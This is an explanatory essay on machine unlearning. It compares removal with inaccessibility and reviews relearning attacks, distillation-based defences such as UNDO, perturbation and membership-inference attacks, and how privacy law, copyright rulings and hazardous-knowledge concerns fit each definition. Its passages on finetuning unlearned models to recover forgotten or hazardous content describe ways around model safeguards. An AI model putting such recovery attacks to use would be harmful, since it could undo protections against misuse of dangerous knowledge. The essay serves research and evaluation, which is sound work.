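Many unlearning methods train a model to make some outputs less likely and keep others unchanged. At best, such training could make the model's outputs match those of the retrained model. Lee and colleagues tested whether that would be enough. They used models small enough to retrain, and trained the original model to reproduce the retrained model's outputs.

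In the language experiment, the original model had 100 million weights and learned from a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Korean was the content to forget, so the retrained model learned only from the English. Lee and colleagues then trained the original model on both languages to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{retrained}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

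where $x$ is a stretch of text and $p(\cdot\mid x)$ is a model's probabilities for the next token. They gave a fresh network with random weights the same training. For both networks the divergence fell almost to zero, so both responded to Korean much as a model that had never learned it.

The relearning attack finetuned each model on Korean for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates. Each run used about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean the original model had learned from. The matched original relearned Korean quickly. The fresh network was much slower, about as slow as the retrained model. The order was the same at every learning rate.

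The arithmetic version gave the same pattern. Models with 300 million weights kept addition and subtraction and had to forget multiplication and division.

The two matched networks learned from the same outputs on the same texts and differed only in their starting weights. Something in the original's weights must therefore have survived the matching and made Korean easier to relearn.

A network with two weights, $u$ and $v$, and the output $uvx$ for an input $x$ shows how this can happen. Suppose the original has $u=1$ and $v=3$, so it answers $3$ when $x=1$. The retrained network never met this input and still has its starting weights, say $u=0$ and $v=0.1$, so it answers $0$. Training the original to answer $0$ in small gradient steps keeps $v^2-u^2$ constant at $8$, so it ends with $u=0$ and $v=\sqrt{8}\approx 2.83$. The two networks now give the same output for every input. But the gradient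 for $u$ is proportional to $v$. After one step of relearning at a learning rate of 0.05, the matched network answers

$$0.05\times 3\times v^2 = 1.2,$$

while the retrained one answers $0.0015$. The trace is in $v$, which has no effect on the output as long as $u$ is zero. It is also a trace in Deeb and Roger's sense, because an original with $v=4$ would have ended at $\sqrt{15}$ instead.

The original may also have relearned quickly because it had trained on two billion tokens before the matching began, and longer training might make any new language easier to learn. Rosati and colleagues' rescaling experiment showed that relearning speed can change without any change in what a model knows. But the fresh network had trained on about twice as many tokens as the retrained model, and the two relearned at similar speeds, which is evidence against this explanation. Finetuning all three models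 on a third language would show whether it is right. If the matched original learned that language no faster than the others, its advantage in Korean would have to come from something specific to Korean.

### Distilling into a damaged copy

Training one network on another's outputs is called distillation. Since the fresh network resisted relearning, Lee and colleagues tried distillation without a retrained model. They unlearned with an ordinary method (gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt), then distilled the unlearned model into a network with random weights. MaxEnt trains a model to give every token the same probability on forget-set text.

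The distilled networks relearned more slowly than their teachers in every case, and some came close to the retrained model. The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic, where the student was limited by the teacher outputs it learned from. The RMU teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and it kept less of its addition and subtraction ability.

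During distillation, the new network takes Korean text as input, though it learns only the teacher's predictions about that text. This is harmless when the aim is to lose a skill. But if the forget set were one person's medical records, the developer would be using those records again, and nothing guarantees that the resulting weights have the distribution that exact unlearning requires.

Distilling into a random network costs about as much as the original training. To save some of that, Lee and colleagues propose UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which distils the unlearned model into a damaged copy of itself. The damaged copy has the weights

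$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is a set of fresh random weights, $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ the copy is a random network. Distillation continues until the copy reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained material, or has gone through the pretraining data once. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning slower and the repair more expensive. The strongest settings, which matched the retrained model's resistance at 60–80% of its cost, needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

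UNDO's noise step removes little information. The experiments on small models mostly used $\beta=0.1$. With $\alpha=0.6$, dividing the damaged weights by 0.4 recovers the weights from before the step, plus noise 0.15 times the size of a fresh network's weights. For tests on WMDP, Lee and colleagues used $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=0$, which multiplies every weight by 0.75, so dividing by 0.75 reverses the step exactly. If UNDO removes the content, the distillation afterwards must do it. The evidence for that is the models' slow relearning within the number of training steps tested.

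The savings are also far from established for larger models. The WMDP tests used Gemma-2-2B, a published model with about 2 billion weights, which scored 55% on general exam questions before UNDO and 49% afterwards at $\alpha=0.25$. At $\alpha=0.6$, a setting that worked on the small tasks, it scored 25%, no better than guessing. UNDO did slow relearning on WMDP, but it balanced resistance and usefulness only about as well as methods that need less compute.

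Lee and colleagues blame too little distillation, which is plausible. Repairing the small language model at $\alpha=0.6$ took about 35% of its pretraining data. The same share for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens, but they used 300 million. They expect a company with the original data and enough computing power to do better, but nobody has shown this experimentally.

### Slightly altered examples

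Outputs can also match on the forget set and differ right beside it. Hsu and colleagues tested image classifiers on forgotten pictures with small changes that a person would hardly notice. For a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$, they define residual knowledge as

$$r_\tau(x,y) = \frac{\Pr[m(x')=y]}{\Pr[a(x')=y]},$$

where $m$ is the unlearned model, $a$ is the retrained one and $x'$ is a randomly altered copy of $x$, at most $\tau$ away from it. If the unlearned model recognises 90 of 100 altered copies and the retrained model recognises 60, the ratio is 1.5.

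On CIFAR-10, over 7% of the forgotten pictures showed residual knowledge with changes of size 0.03. On a smaller set of images, a method called NTK looked good by the usual measure, getting 7.0% of the forgotten pictures wrong compared with 8.3% for the retrained network, but its residual knowledge stayed above 1. NegGrad+, a form of gradient difference, also came fairly close to the retrained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it relearned the forget set in one epoch, while the retrained network took about 17.

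The 7% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two retrained networks would differ in the same way. Hsu and colleagues give the retrained network a ratio of exactly 1, but this ratio only compares the network with itself.

They also claim to prove that such disagreement is inevitable for high-dimensional inputs, even under $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning. The theorem is weaker than this claim, because its lower bound on the probability of disagreement can't exceed $2\delta/(1-e^{-\varepsilon})$, which is about 1 in 30,000 at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. The proof also assumes that the two models already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

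Hsu and colleagues' remedy, RURK, finetunes the model to do well on the retain set and badly on altered copies of the forgotten pictures. It keeps the ratio near 1 for very small changes and pushes it below 1 for larger ones. They consider a ratio below 1 more tolerable than one above it. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop people from using the forgotten pictures, but a model with a ratio below 1 doesn't match the retrained one. The RURK model also needed more than 30 epochs to relearn the forget set.

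### Getting content from a model that never learned it

Removal doesn't make content unobtainable. One reason is that exact unlearning leaves in place whatever a model can learn from the retain set, as with the second web page about the WHO. Even if the retain set never states the year the WHO was founded, it may include a report on the organization's fiftieth anniversary in 1998, and a retrained model that can subtract may still answer 1948.

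In one of Hsu and colleagues' experiments, a network retrained without half the pictures of one CIFAR-10 class still recognised about 90.5% of the missing pictures, because it had learned the class from the other half. Exact unlearning would fully succeed here under the removal definition, but it would be almost useless to someone who wanted the network to stop recognising those pictures.

Deeb and Roger's definition excludes the anniversary report because it requires the weights to hold zero information about the year itself, wherever the model learned it. But a model that meets this definition can still give the year if the user supplies it. When someone pastes in a page about the WHO and asks for the founding year, all the information needed comes from the prompt, so a correct answer is not evidence against removal.

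Supplying a single date in the prompt hardly matters, because the user already had the answer. It matters more for technical material, because a model can do a lot with a document it has never seen. For example, *Deep Ignorance* uses one prompt to have a language model turn a dense scientific text into a lecture that explains complex concepts clearly and connects them to the real world. It uses another to generate a multiple-choice exam on knowledge "likely to be unique to the document". The model needs general skill for these tasks, but it can take the facts from the text it is given.

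The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 10,000 steps of finetuning, but that result covers only attackers who try to put the knowledge into the weights. A user with the right document can put it in the prompt instead. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argued in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that unlearning is therefore not enough to control what generative models are used for.

Removal can still hinder users because they have to find the right document and recognise it, which is especially hard when the knowledge is scattered over many papers. But to stop users who already have the papers, a developer also has to check prompts and replies, which is possible only while the model runs on the developer's own computers.

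Part of the disagreement comes from using "inaccessible" in two ways. It can mean that attackers get no more from the unlearned model than from the retrained one. Pasting a page of the content into the prompt doesn't refute that claim, because it works equally well on both models. "Inaccessible" can also mean that users can't get the content at all, which a single pasted page refutes. Exact unlearning can't guarantee this stronger claim, though it does guarantee the first one against attackers who have only the new model.

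### Telling that a record was used

A developer can hide what a record says without hiding that the model learned from it. For example, a hospital's model might never reveal a patient's diagnosis but still respond to her record in a way that shows the hospital treated her. Membership inference attacks look for such signs, usually in the model's confidence, which tends to be higher on training examples.

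After unlearning, the attacker has to distinguish a record that the model learned and then unlearned from one that it never learned. Some records are easier to recognise than others, so the model's response to an average record is a poor guide. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced U-LiRA, an attack that estimates the expected response for each record separately.

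Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, extended this approach. Their attacker can query the unlearned model but has neither its weights nor the original. The attacker knows the training and unlearning methods, and uses them to train 90 models on similar data. Some of these models learn the record and then unlearn it. Others never learn it, but unlearn other records. Both groups give a range of confidences for the record, and the attacker compares the real model's confidence $c$ with the two ranges:

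$$\Lambda = \frac{p(c \mid \text{learned, then unlearned})}{p(c \mid \text{never learned})}.$$

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the record was in the training data.

A second test instead checks whether unlearning matches retraining. The tester sees a response from either a model that learned the record and then unlearned it or a model trained without the record, and must decide which kind of model produced it. This isn't a realistic attack, since an outsider would never receive responses chosen in this way.

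The table gives results for two methods on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the percentage of unlearned records that the test identified when set to wrongly pick 1% of the other records. Random guessing at that setting would also identify 1%.

| Unlearning method | Was the record used? | Unlearned or retrained? |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$-sparse | 1.4% | 23.3% |
| Scrub | 11.8% | 8.8% |

The $\ell_1$-sparse method deletes the smallest weights and finetunes the rest on the retain set. It hid the use of these records almost completely, but it was the easier of the two methods to tell apart from retraining. Both results can hold because unlearning can change how a model responds to records it never saw. If unlearning shifts the model's confidence on used and unused records alike, the first test finds nothing, but the second test still detects the shift.

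The method also achieved some of its secrecy by forgetting too much. In a related experiment by Naderloui and colleagues, the retrained network got 96% of retained pictures of the kind that a network has to memorise right, while the $\ell_1$-sparse network got only 45% right.

Scrub trains the model to move away from its old predictions on the forget set and to keep them on the retain set. Its 11.8% applies to records that Naderloui and colleagues chose because the original model had memorised them. Their own version of U-LiRA identified 1.1% of random records from one class and 8.6% of the memorised records, so most of the increase from 1.1% to 11.8% came from the choice of records rather than the newer attack. An evaluation on random records can therefore miss a few people who remain exposed.

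Matching the retrained model's accuracy doesn't show that the data was removed either. In one comparison, Scrub and a form of gradient ascent were both about 7.5 points away from the retrained network's accuracy on the forget set, but the attack identified 8.5% of the memorised records after Scrub and 22.8% after gradient ascent. The same problem appeared in small language models that had to forget particular seven-token sequences from Wikipedia text, where the attack identified up to 54% of the sequences.

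These attacks need many extra training runs and good knowledge of the developer's methods, so they show what a capable attacker could do, not what an ordinary user would find out. They also don't recover content, because the attacker must already have the record to ask about it. A failed attack doesn't show that the model has lost the content, because the model may have learned it from other records.

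### When a result does carry over

A guarantee of removal does give some protection against attackers. If a method achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning, then for any attack that works from the unlearned model,

$$\Pr[\text{success on unlearned}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{success on retrained}] + \delta.$$

This follows from the definition, because an attack is one way of processing the weights. It supports a claim of inaccessibility only if three conditions hold.

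A removal guarantee ensures that content is inaccessible only if the retrained model also lacks that content. If an attack succeeds on 2% of retrained models and $\delta$ is negligible, it succeeds on at most 2.2% of unlearned models at $\varepsilon=0.1$, and on at most 5.4% at $\varepsilon=1$. If it succeeds on 60% of retrained models, the limit at $\varepsilon=1$ is 163%, so the guarantee doesn't constrain the attack's success rate.

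A result also carries over only if both claims are about the same content. A guarantee for a thousand deleted papers covers the influence of those papers, but not the subject they discuss. Triantafillou and colleagues call removing the papers' influence untraining and removing knowledge of the subject unlearning.

Finally, the attacker must have the access that the guarantee assumes, meaning the unlearned model and nothing else that depends on the deleted data. An old copy of the original model breaks this condition. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, show that access to both models can also expose people who never asked for deletion. They trained image classifiers, removed 5% of the training data and retrained from scratch, which is exact unlearning. Their attacker can query both versions and compares the confidence in the correct label before and after:

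$$\Delta(x,y) = p_{\text{retrained}}(y\mid x) - p_{\text{original}}(y\mid x).$$

The confidence hardly changed between versions for pictures in the retain set, because both versions had memorised them, but it changed more for pictures that neither version had seen. An attacker who measured this change could tell the two groups apart on CIFAR-10 with 91–94% accuracy, compared with 82–86% for an attacker who could query only one version.

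Some of that advantage may come from an unusually poor retrained model. One network's accuracy on new pictures fell from 81% to 67% when it was retrained without just 5% of its data, and a drop that large would shift its confidence on unseen pictures anyway. But on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point and the attack was still right 82% of the time. Exact unlearning does not guarantee protection for the retained records. The experiment shows that a company can carry out a deletion perfectly and still reveal more about its other customers to anyone who can compare the model before and after.

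A result can carry over in the other direction only if the class of attackers has no limits. Take the two worlds in which the WHO began in 1948 or 1949, with unlearned weights distributed as $P_{48}$ and $P_{49}$. Someone who sees the weights and has unlimited computing power can guess the year correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\max_E \big|P_{48}(E) - P_{49}(E)\big|.$$

If an attacker with unlimited computing power can do no better than chance at telling the two distributions apart, the distributions are identical and the weights hold no information about the year. Inaccessibility to every conceivable attacker is therefore the same as removal in Deeb and Roger's sense. If the definition covers only attackers with limited computing power, the weights may still hold the year in a form those attackers can't read, just as an encrypted file still holds its contents after the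 key is lost.

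## Which definition fits privacy, copyright and dangerous knowledge?

Whether a developer needs removal or inaccessibility depends on the harm it wants to prevent. Two surveys match purposes to definitions in nearly opposite ways. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may require only suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls for equivalence to a retrained model for hazardous knowledge, but accepts weaker internal representations for personal data and suppression for copyrighted text. It starts from how much access an attacker has, rather than from the legal or application requirements that Ren and colleagues use.

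In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that removal and suppression can't replace each other. They define removal as taking specific items out of the training data and retraining. Removal therefore can't target a concept such as Spiderman, which a model learns by combining information from many sources. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, through further training or a filter around the model, but the information behind them may remain in the weights.

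### Two reasons to ask for deletion

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their personal data erased when, for example, a company no longer needs it, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that they have since withdrawn. Researchers often assume that this right extends to trained models, but Bogen and colleagues note that this is still debated.

Suppose one woman withdraws her consent to the use of her medical records, and another finds that a chatbot gives out her phone number. The first woman objects to the use of her data, so the harm doesn't depend on an attacker. Removal fits her request, and the reference is a model retrained without her records. Suppression wouldn't address her complaint, because the company would still be using a model trained on her records. Bogen and colleagues point out that in such a case it may not matter if the model can still infer things about her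 from data that other people agreed to share.

The second woman wants to keep strangers from getting her number. Removal may not be enough for her, since a retrained model could still produce the number if another web page in the retain set contained it. Removal may also be more than she needs, because the company could block the number with a filter, although the filter might have to store the number to recognise it.

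The two cases also require different evidence. For the medical records, the company would have to show that it ran a sound procedure, and membership inference tests on those records could reveal failures. For the phone number, it would have to show that people with the access and skill of likely callers can't extract it from the model.

Finding the data is hard in both cases. Experts at a meeting of researchers and data-protection regulators pointed out that people write the same address in many ways (Gray and Smith, 2025, *Technologist Roundtable*). Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's pictures covers family photographs, or those where the person is only in the background. Until the company answers such questions, it has no forget set and therefore no retrained model to match. The experts at the meeting also discussed collecting requests until the next scheduled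 retraining, but thought this might be impractical because companies may update an old base model instead of training a new one.

European law has accepted suppression as a kind of forgetting before. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on requests to remove links from Google's search results. According to Bogen and colleagues, Google had to hide the links from people searching within the EU but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Its measures had to "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" those people from reaching the links. This is a standard of inaccessibility to ordinary users of a search engine.

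### The European test for an anonymous model

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, addressed the separate question of whether a model trained on personal data is itself subject to data-protection law. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats such a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone will extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else.

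The opinion covers all four parts of a claim of inaccessibility.

| Part of the claim | What regulators should consider |
|---|---|
| Content | Personal data about anyone whose data trained the model |
| Access | Queries and direct access to the model, and whether the model is public or internal |
| Aids | Additional information that would identify someone and that the attacker may have |
| Budget | The cost and time of getting that information, and the available technology |

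The test therefore resembles inaccessibility much more than removal. The outcome depends on whether anyone could obtain the data by reasonable means, even though the EDPB's acknowledgement that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters sounds like a concern about traces. If the weights held a patient's diagnosis in a form that nobody could feasibly read, the model might pass the test, but it would fail Deeb and Roger's definition. The test also involves no comparison with a retrained model.

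The EDPB's standard is still demanding. The likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model has to be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average isn't enough if a few people's records remain exposed. An output filter may reduce what users can get through queries, but it doesn't protect against someone with direct access to the weights. The attacks to consider include membership inference as well as attacks that recover content. Regulators should also consider technological developments, so the company can't rely only on what attackers can do today. The EDPB adds that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

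Making a model anonymous doesn't settle the first woman's complaint. If a company unlawfully trains a model on personal data and then makes it anonymous, the GDPR would, in the EDPB's view, no longer apply to running the model, as long as that involves no personal data. The earlier violation should not affect the model's later use, so the company could keep whatever its model gained from the data. Regulators can still act on the original violation, for example by fining the company or ordering it to erase the dataset or even the model. They may consider whether the company could correct the violation by retraining. Inaccessibility can therefore take a model outside data-protection law, but removal is the better answer to someone who never agreed to the training.

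The opinion's test also appears to leave out a person whose data never entered the training set. Bogen and colleagues describe how a model trained on the records of similar people could correctly infer such a person's illness from a few public details supplied by a user. Exact unlearning would not prevent this, and California's regulators treat such inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile.

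### Do the weights contain a copy?

In copyright law, the weights can matter even if nobody attacks the model. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled on a lawsuit by GEMA, the German collecting society for music rights, against two OpenAI companies. The case concerned lyrics by nine German authors. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that the models had memorised the lyrics and reproduced large parts of them word for word when users simply asked. OpenAI replied that its models don't store particular training data and that their parameters reflect patterns from the whole dataset.

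The court mostly sided with GEMA. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the court found that both the model's memorisation of the lyrics and their delivery to the user counted as reproduction. An exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data but not the training itself. The law firm CMS explains that the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics exist only as probability values spread over many parameters, since the model could produce them in recognisable form. According to another firm, Hogan Lovells, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

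The court made a claim about the weights and supported it with an extraction. According to Peterka Partners' summary of the court's press release, the court treated nearly identical output from simple prompts as evidence of memorisation. This reasoning is sound if the chatbot didn't look the lyrics up online. A request that only names a song contains few of its words, so the rest have to come from the model. If a 15-token prompt produces 300 tokens of lyrics exactly, the adversarial compression ratio is at least 20, far above the threshold of 1.

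A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty argued that the model was itself an infringing copy of its photographs. The judge rejected this because the weights didn't store or reproduce the photographs. In the Munich case, the model had reproduced the lyrics almost word for word. The courts also applied different laws, so the rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Both are first-instance rulings, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* describes the London one as leaving key issues unresolved.

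Neither court used removal as researchers define it. A model can hold many bits of information about a song, such as its subject and rhyme scheme, without being able to reproduce its words. Those bits would violate a requirement of zero mutual information, but they are not a copy in the Munich court's sense, which requires recognisable lyrics. The courts also didn't ask whether the weights match those of a model retrained without the works.

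The Munich ruling counts against the view in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that suppression is enough for copyrighted text. That survey considers someone who prompts a model to show that it recites a protected work, which a filter can prevent. But if the memorised lyrics are a reproduction within the model, a filter prevents only the second reproduction, the one delivered to the user. The ruling's implications are less clear for a model that no longer recites the lyrics when prompted after unlearning, but does so again after finetuning on other songs. GEMA could argue that the copy is still there, because the lyrics would still come from the weights. OpenAI could answer that the model as it stands can no longer produce them. The Munich court did not need to decide this, because simple prompts were enough to produce the lyrics.

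Matching a retrained model can be too weak a standard for copyright. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contains no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse, but it includes people's own photographs, probably from places like Disney World, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. In the United States, courts ask whether a work is "substantially similar" to the protected expression, and no formula can decide that. So even if an unlearned model behaves just like a retrained one, its output may still be unlawful.

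Removal can also go further than copyright requires. US copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts or ideas, and it permits some uses, such as parody. Removing a book's entire influence would also remove facts that anyone may use. Nobody can write the distinction between infringing and permitted uses into a training objective, because the same picture may infringe in one setting and be a permitted parody in another.

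Retraining a model without an artist's work is less useful for settling a copyright dispute than it may seem. In US law, independent creation is a defence, so an AI company might retrain without the work and show that the new model still produces similar pictures. Bogen and colleagues think this argument is wrong, because other copies of the work, or pictures derived from it, may remain in the data. They also object to the artist's opposite argument, that a change in the output after retraining proves the work's influence, because two models trained on the same data can give quite different outputs. Training several models with the work and several without it would help with this second problem, but any copies or derived pictures would still be in the data.

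For some disputes over unauthorised data, though, the retrained model is the right reference. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on another company's AI-generated solutions to mathematics problems, without permission, and later has to unlearn them. The company could make the model refuse those problems, but the model would still be better at mathematics because it had trained on the solutions. The retrained model shows how good the original would have been without them, so an evaluator should compare the two on new problems. Testing only whether the solutions are inaccessible would not detect this improvement, which is the main benefit the company got from the data.

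### Keeping dangerous knowledge from the wrong people

A developer who worries about bioweapons wants to stop people from using the model to cause harm. Virologists usually haven't asked anyone to undo their papers' influence on the model, and the developer wouldn't mind a trace of that influence in the weights if nobody could use it. This favours inaccessibility, as Ren and colleagues suggest. Somebody also has to decide what to block. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must not help with bombs should withhold only step-by-step instructions or a broad range of chemistry, which can't be determined from the training data.

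Removal in the sense of exact unlearning would require the model to match the retrained model on countless harmless questions. It could still leave the danger in place, since the retrained model can get the same facts from other papers or from the prompt. Bogen and colleagues add that people can use harmless-looking output to cause harm, which no change to a model can prevent. According to Gray and Smith, attempts at broader removal, such as unlearning information about bioweapons, can also make a model worse at science in general, or even at writing essays.

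How strong the protection has to be depends on who holds the weights:

- If only the developer has them and users can only send prompts, the developer can filter both prompts and replies. It can also correct its defences when someone finds a new attack.
- If customers can finetune the model through an online service, relearning attacks belong in the claim.
- If anyone can download the weights, the developer can't withdraw them or limit what people try.

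The case for removal is strongest when a model's weights are public, because attackers may eventually recover inaccessible information as their methods and computers improve. No later method can extract a hazardous fact from weights that hold no information about it. This supports the call in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* for more than suppression.

Neither version of removal fits dangerous knowledge well, because nobody has a complete forget set for hazardous biology and some of the subject can be inferred from ordinary textbooks. The most sensible aim is for attackers to get no more from the public model than from a comparable model that never learned the hazardous material. A model pretrained on filtered data can serve as the comparison. If attackers could learn the same things as easily from public sources, a small remaining difference would matter little. If the knowledge is rare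 and the possible harm very large, the developer has to allow for untried attacks, and it may be safer not to publish the weights.

### Should one word cover all of this?

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deletion judged against a retrained model, and to give other aims other names, such as suppression, editing or alignment. Their best evidence is how researchers have used benchmarks. TOFU compares an unlearned model with a retrained one, but several later papers dropped that comparison and counted any failure to reproduce an answer as success. By that measure, a model that refuses every question does very well, and may score better than a retrained model, which sometimes gives a partly correct answer.

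They also agree that for many products it's enough if the model doesn't answer, but deny that this shows the data's influence is gone. To the objection that nobody can afford to retrain the largest models, they reply that a researcher can use a substitute and say what it stands for, or make a weaker claim. Another objection is that the retrained model may not be what anyone wants, since it may invent answers or may still have learned the content from other documents. They accept both consequences and regard any stricter demand as a matter of policy.

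These replies support the definition better than they support reserving the word "unlearning" for it. Triantafillou and colleagues also want stricter language, but they call the same kind of deletion "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept. If researchers followed both proposals, the confusion would get worse. Yoon and colleagues' categories also have no obvious place for Deeb and Roger's definition, which uses no retrained model. An easier solution is to keep the common word and add a qualifier, such as "data unlearning" or "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues accept this if each qualifier comes with a definite guarantee and a baseline.

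### What a developer should publish

A developer that claims a model has unlearned something should state the purpose, the definition, the reference model, the attacker and the control. The same model can often serve as both reference and control. The table gives an example for each purpose.

| | Medical records after a withdrawal of consent | Song lyrics | Hazardous biology, public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
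| Purpose | Undo the use of the records | Keep the lyrics out of the model and its replies | Give no help to someone who wants to misuse a virus |
| Definition | Removal, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if the developer can prove them | Removal of the wording, and inaccessibility to users | Inaccessibility, compared with a model that never learned the material |
| Reference model | Retrained without the records | Trained without the lyrics or copies of them | Pretrained on filtered data |
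| Attacker | Someone who has the records and can query the unlearned model | Someone with short prompts, and someone who can finetune on other songs | Someone who has the weights, related texts and a stated number of training steps |
| Control | Several retrained models with different seeds | The reference model, with the same prompts and finetuning | The reference model, with the same attack and learning rates |

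If the developer can't afford to train the reference model, Yoon and colleagues suggest using the last version saved before the forget set entered training, or a retraining study on a smaller model. The developer should then say how the substitute differs from the reference model. The entry on the attacker should list any help the attacker has. For claims of anonymity, the EDPB wants regulators to check who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, along with the results. Any such statement should include those details, because a later reader needs them to judge whether a new attack falls within the claim.

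Many companies could currently fill in only part of the table. The experts at Gray and Smith's July 2025 meeting agreed that developers were not yet routinely using exact or approximate unlearning, and that most relied on filters instead. A company with only a filter can claim that information is inaccessible to users of its own service, but it has no grounds to claim that the information has been removed. The filter's protection ends if the model's weights leak.
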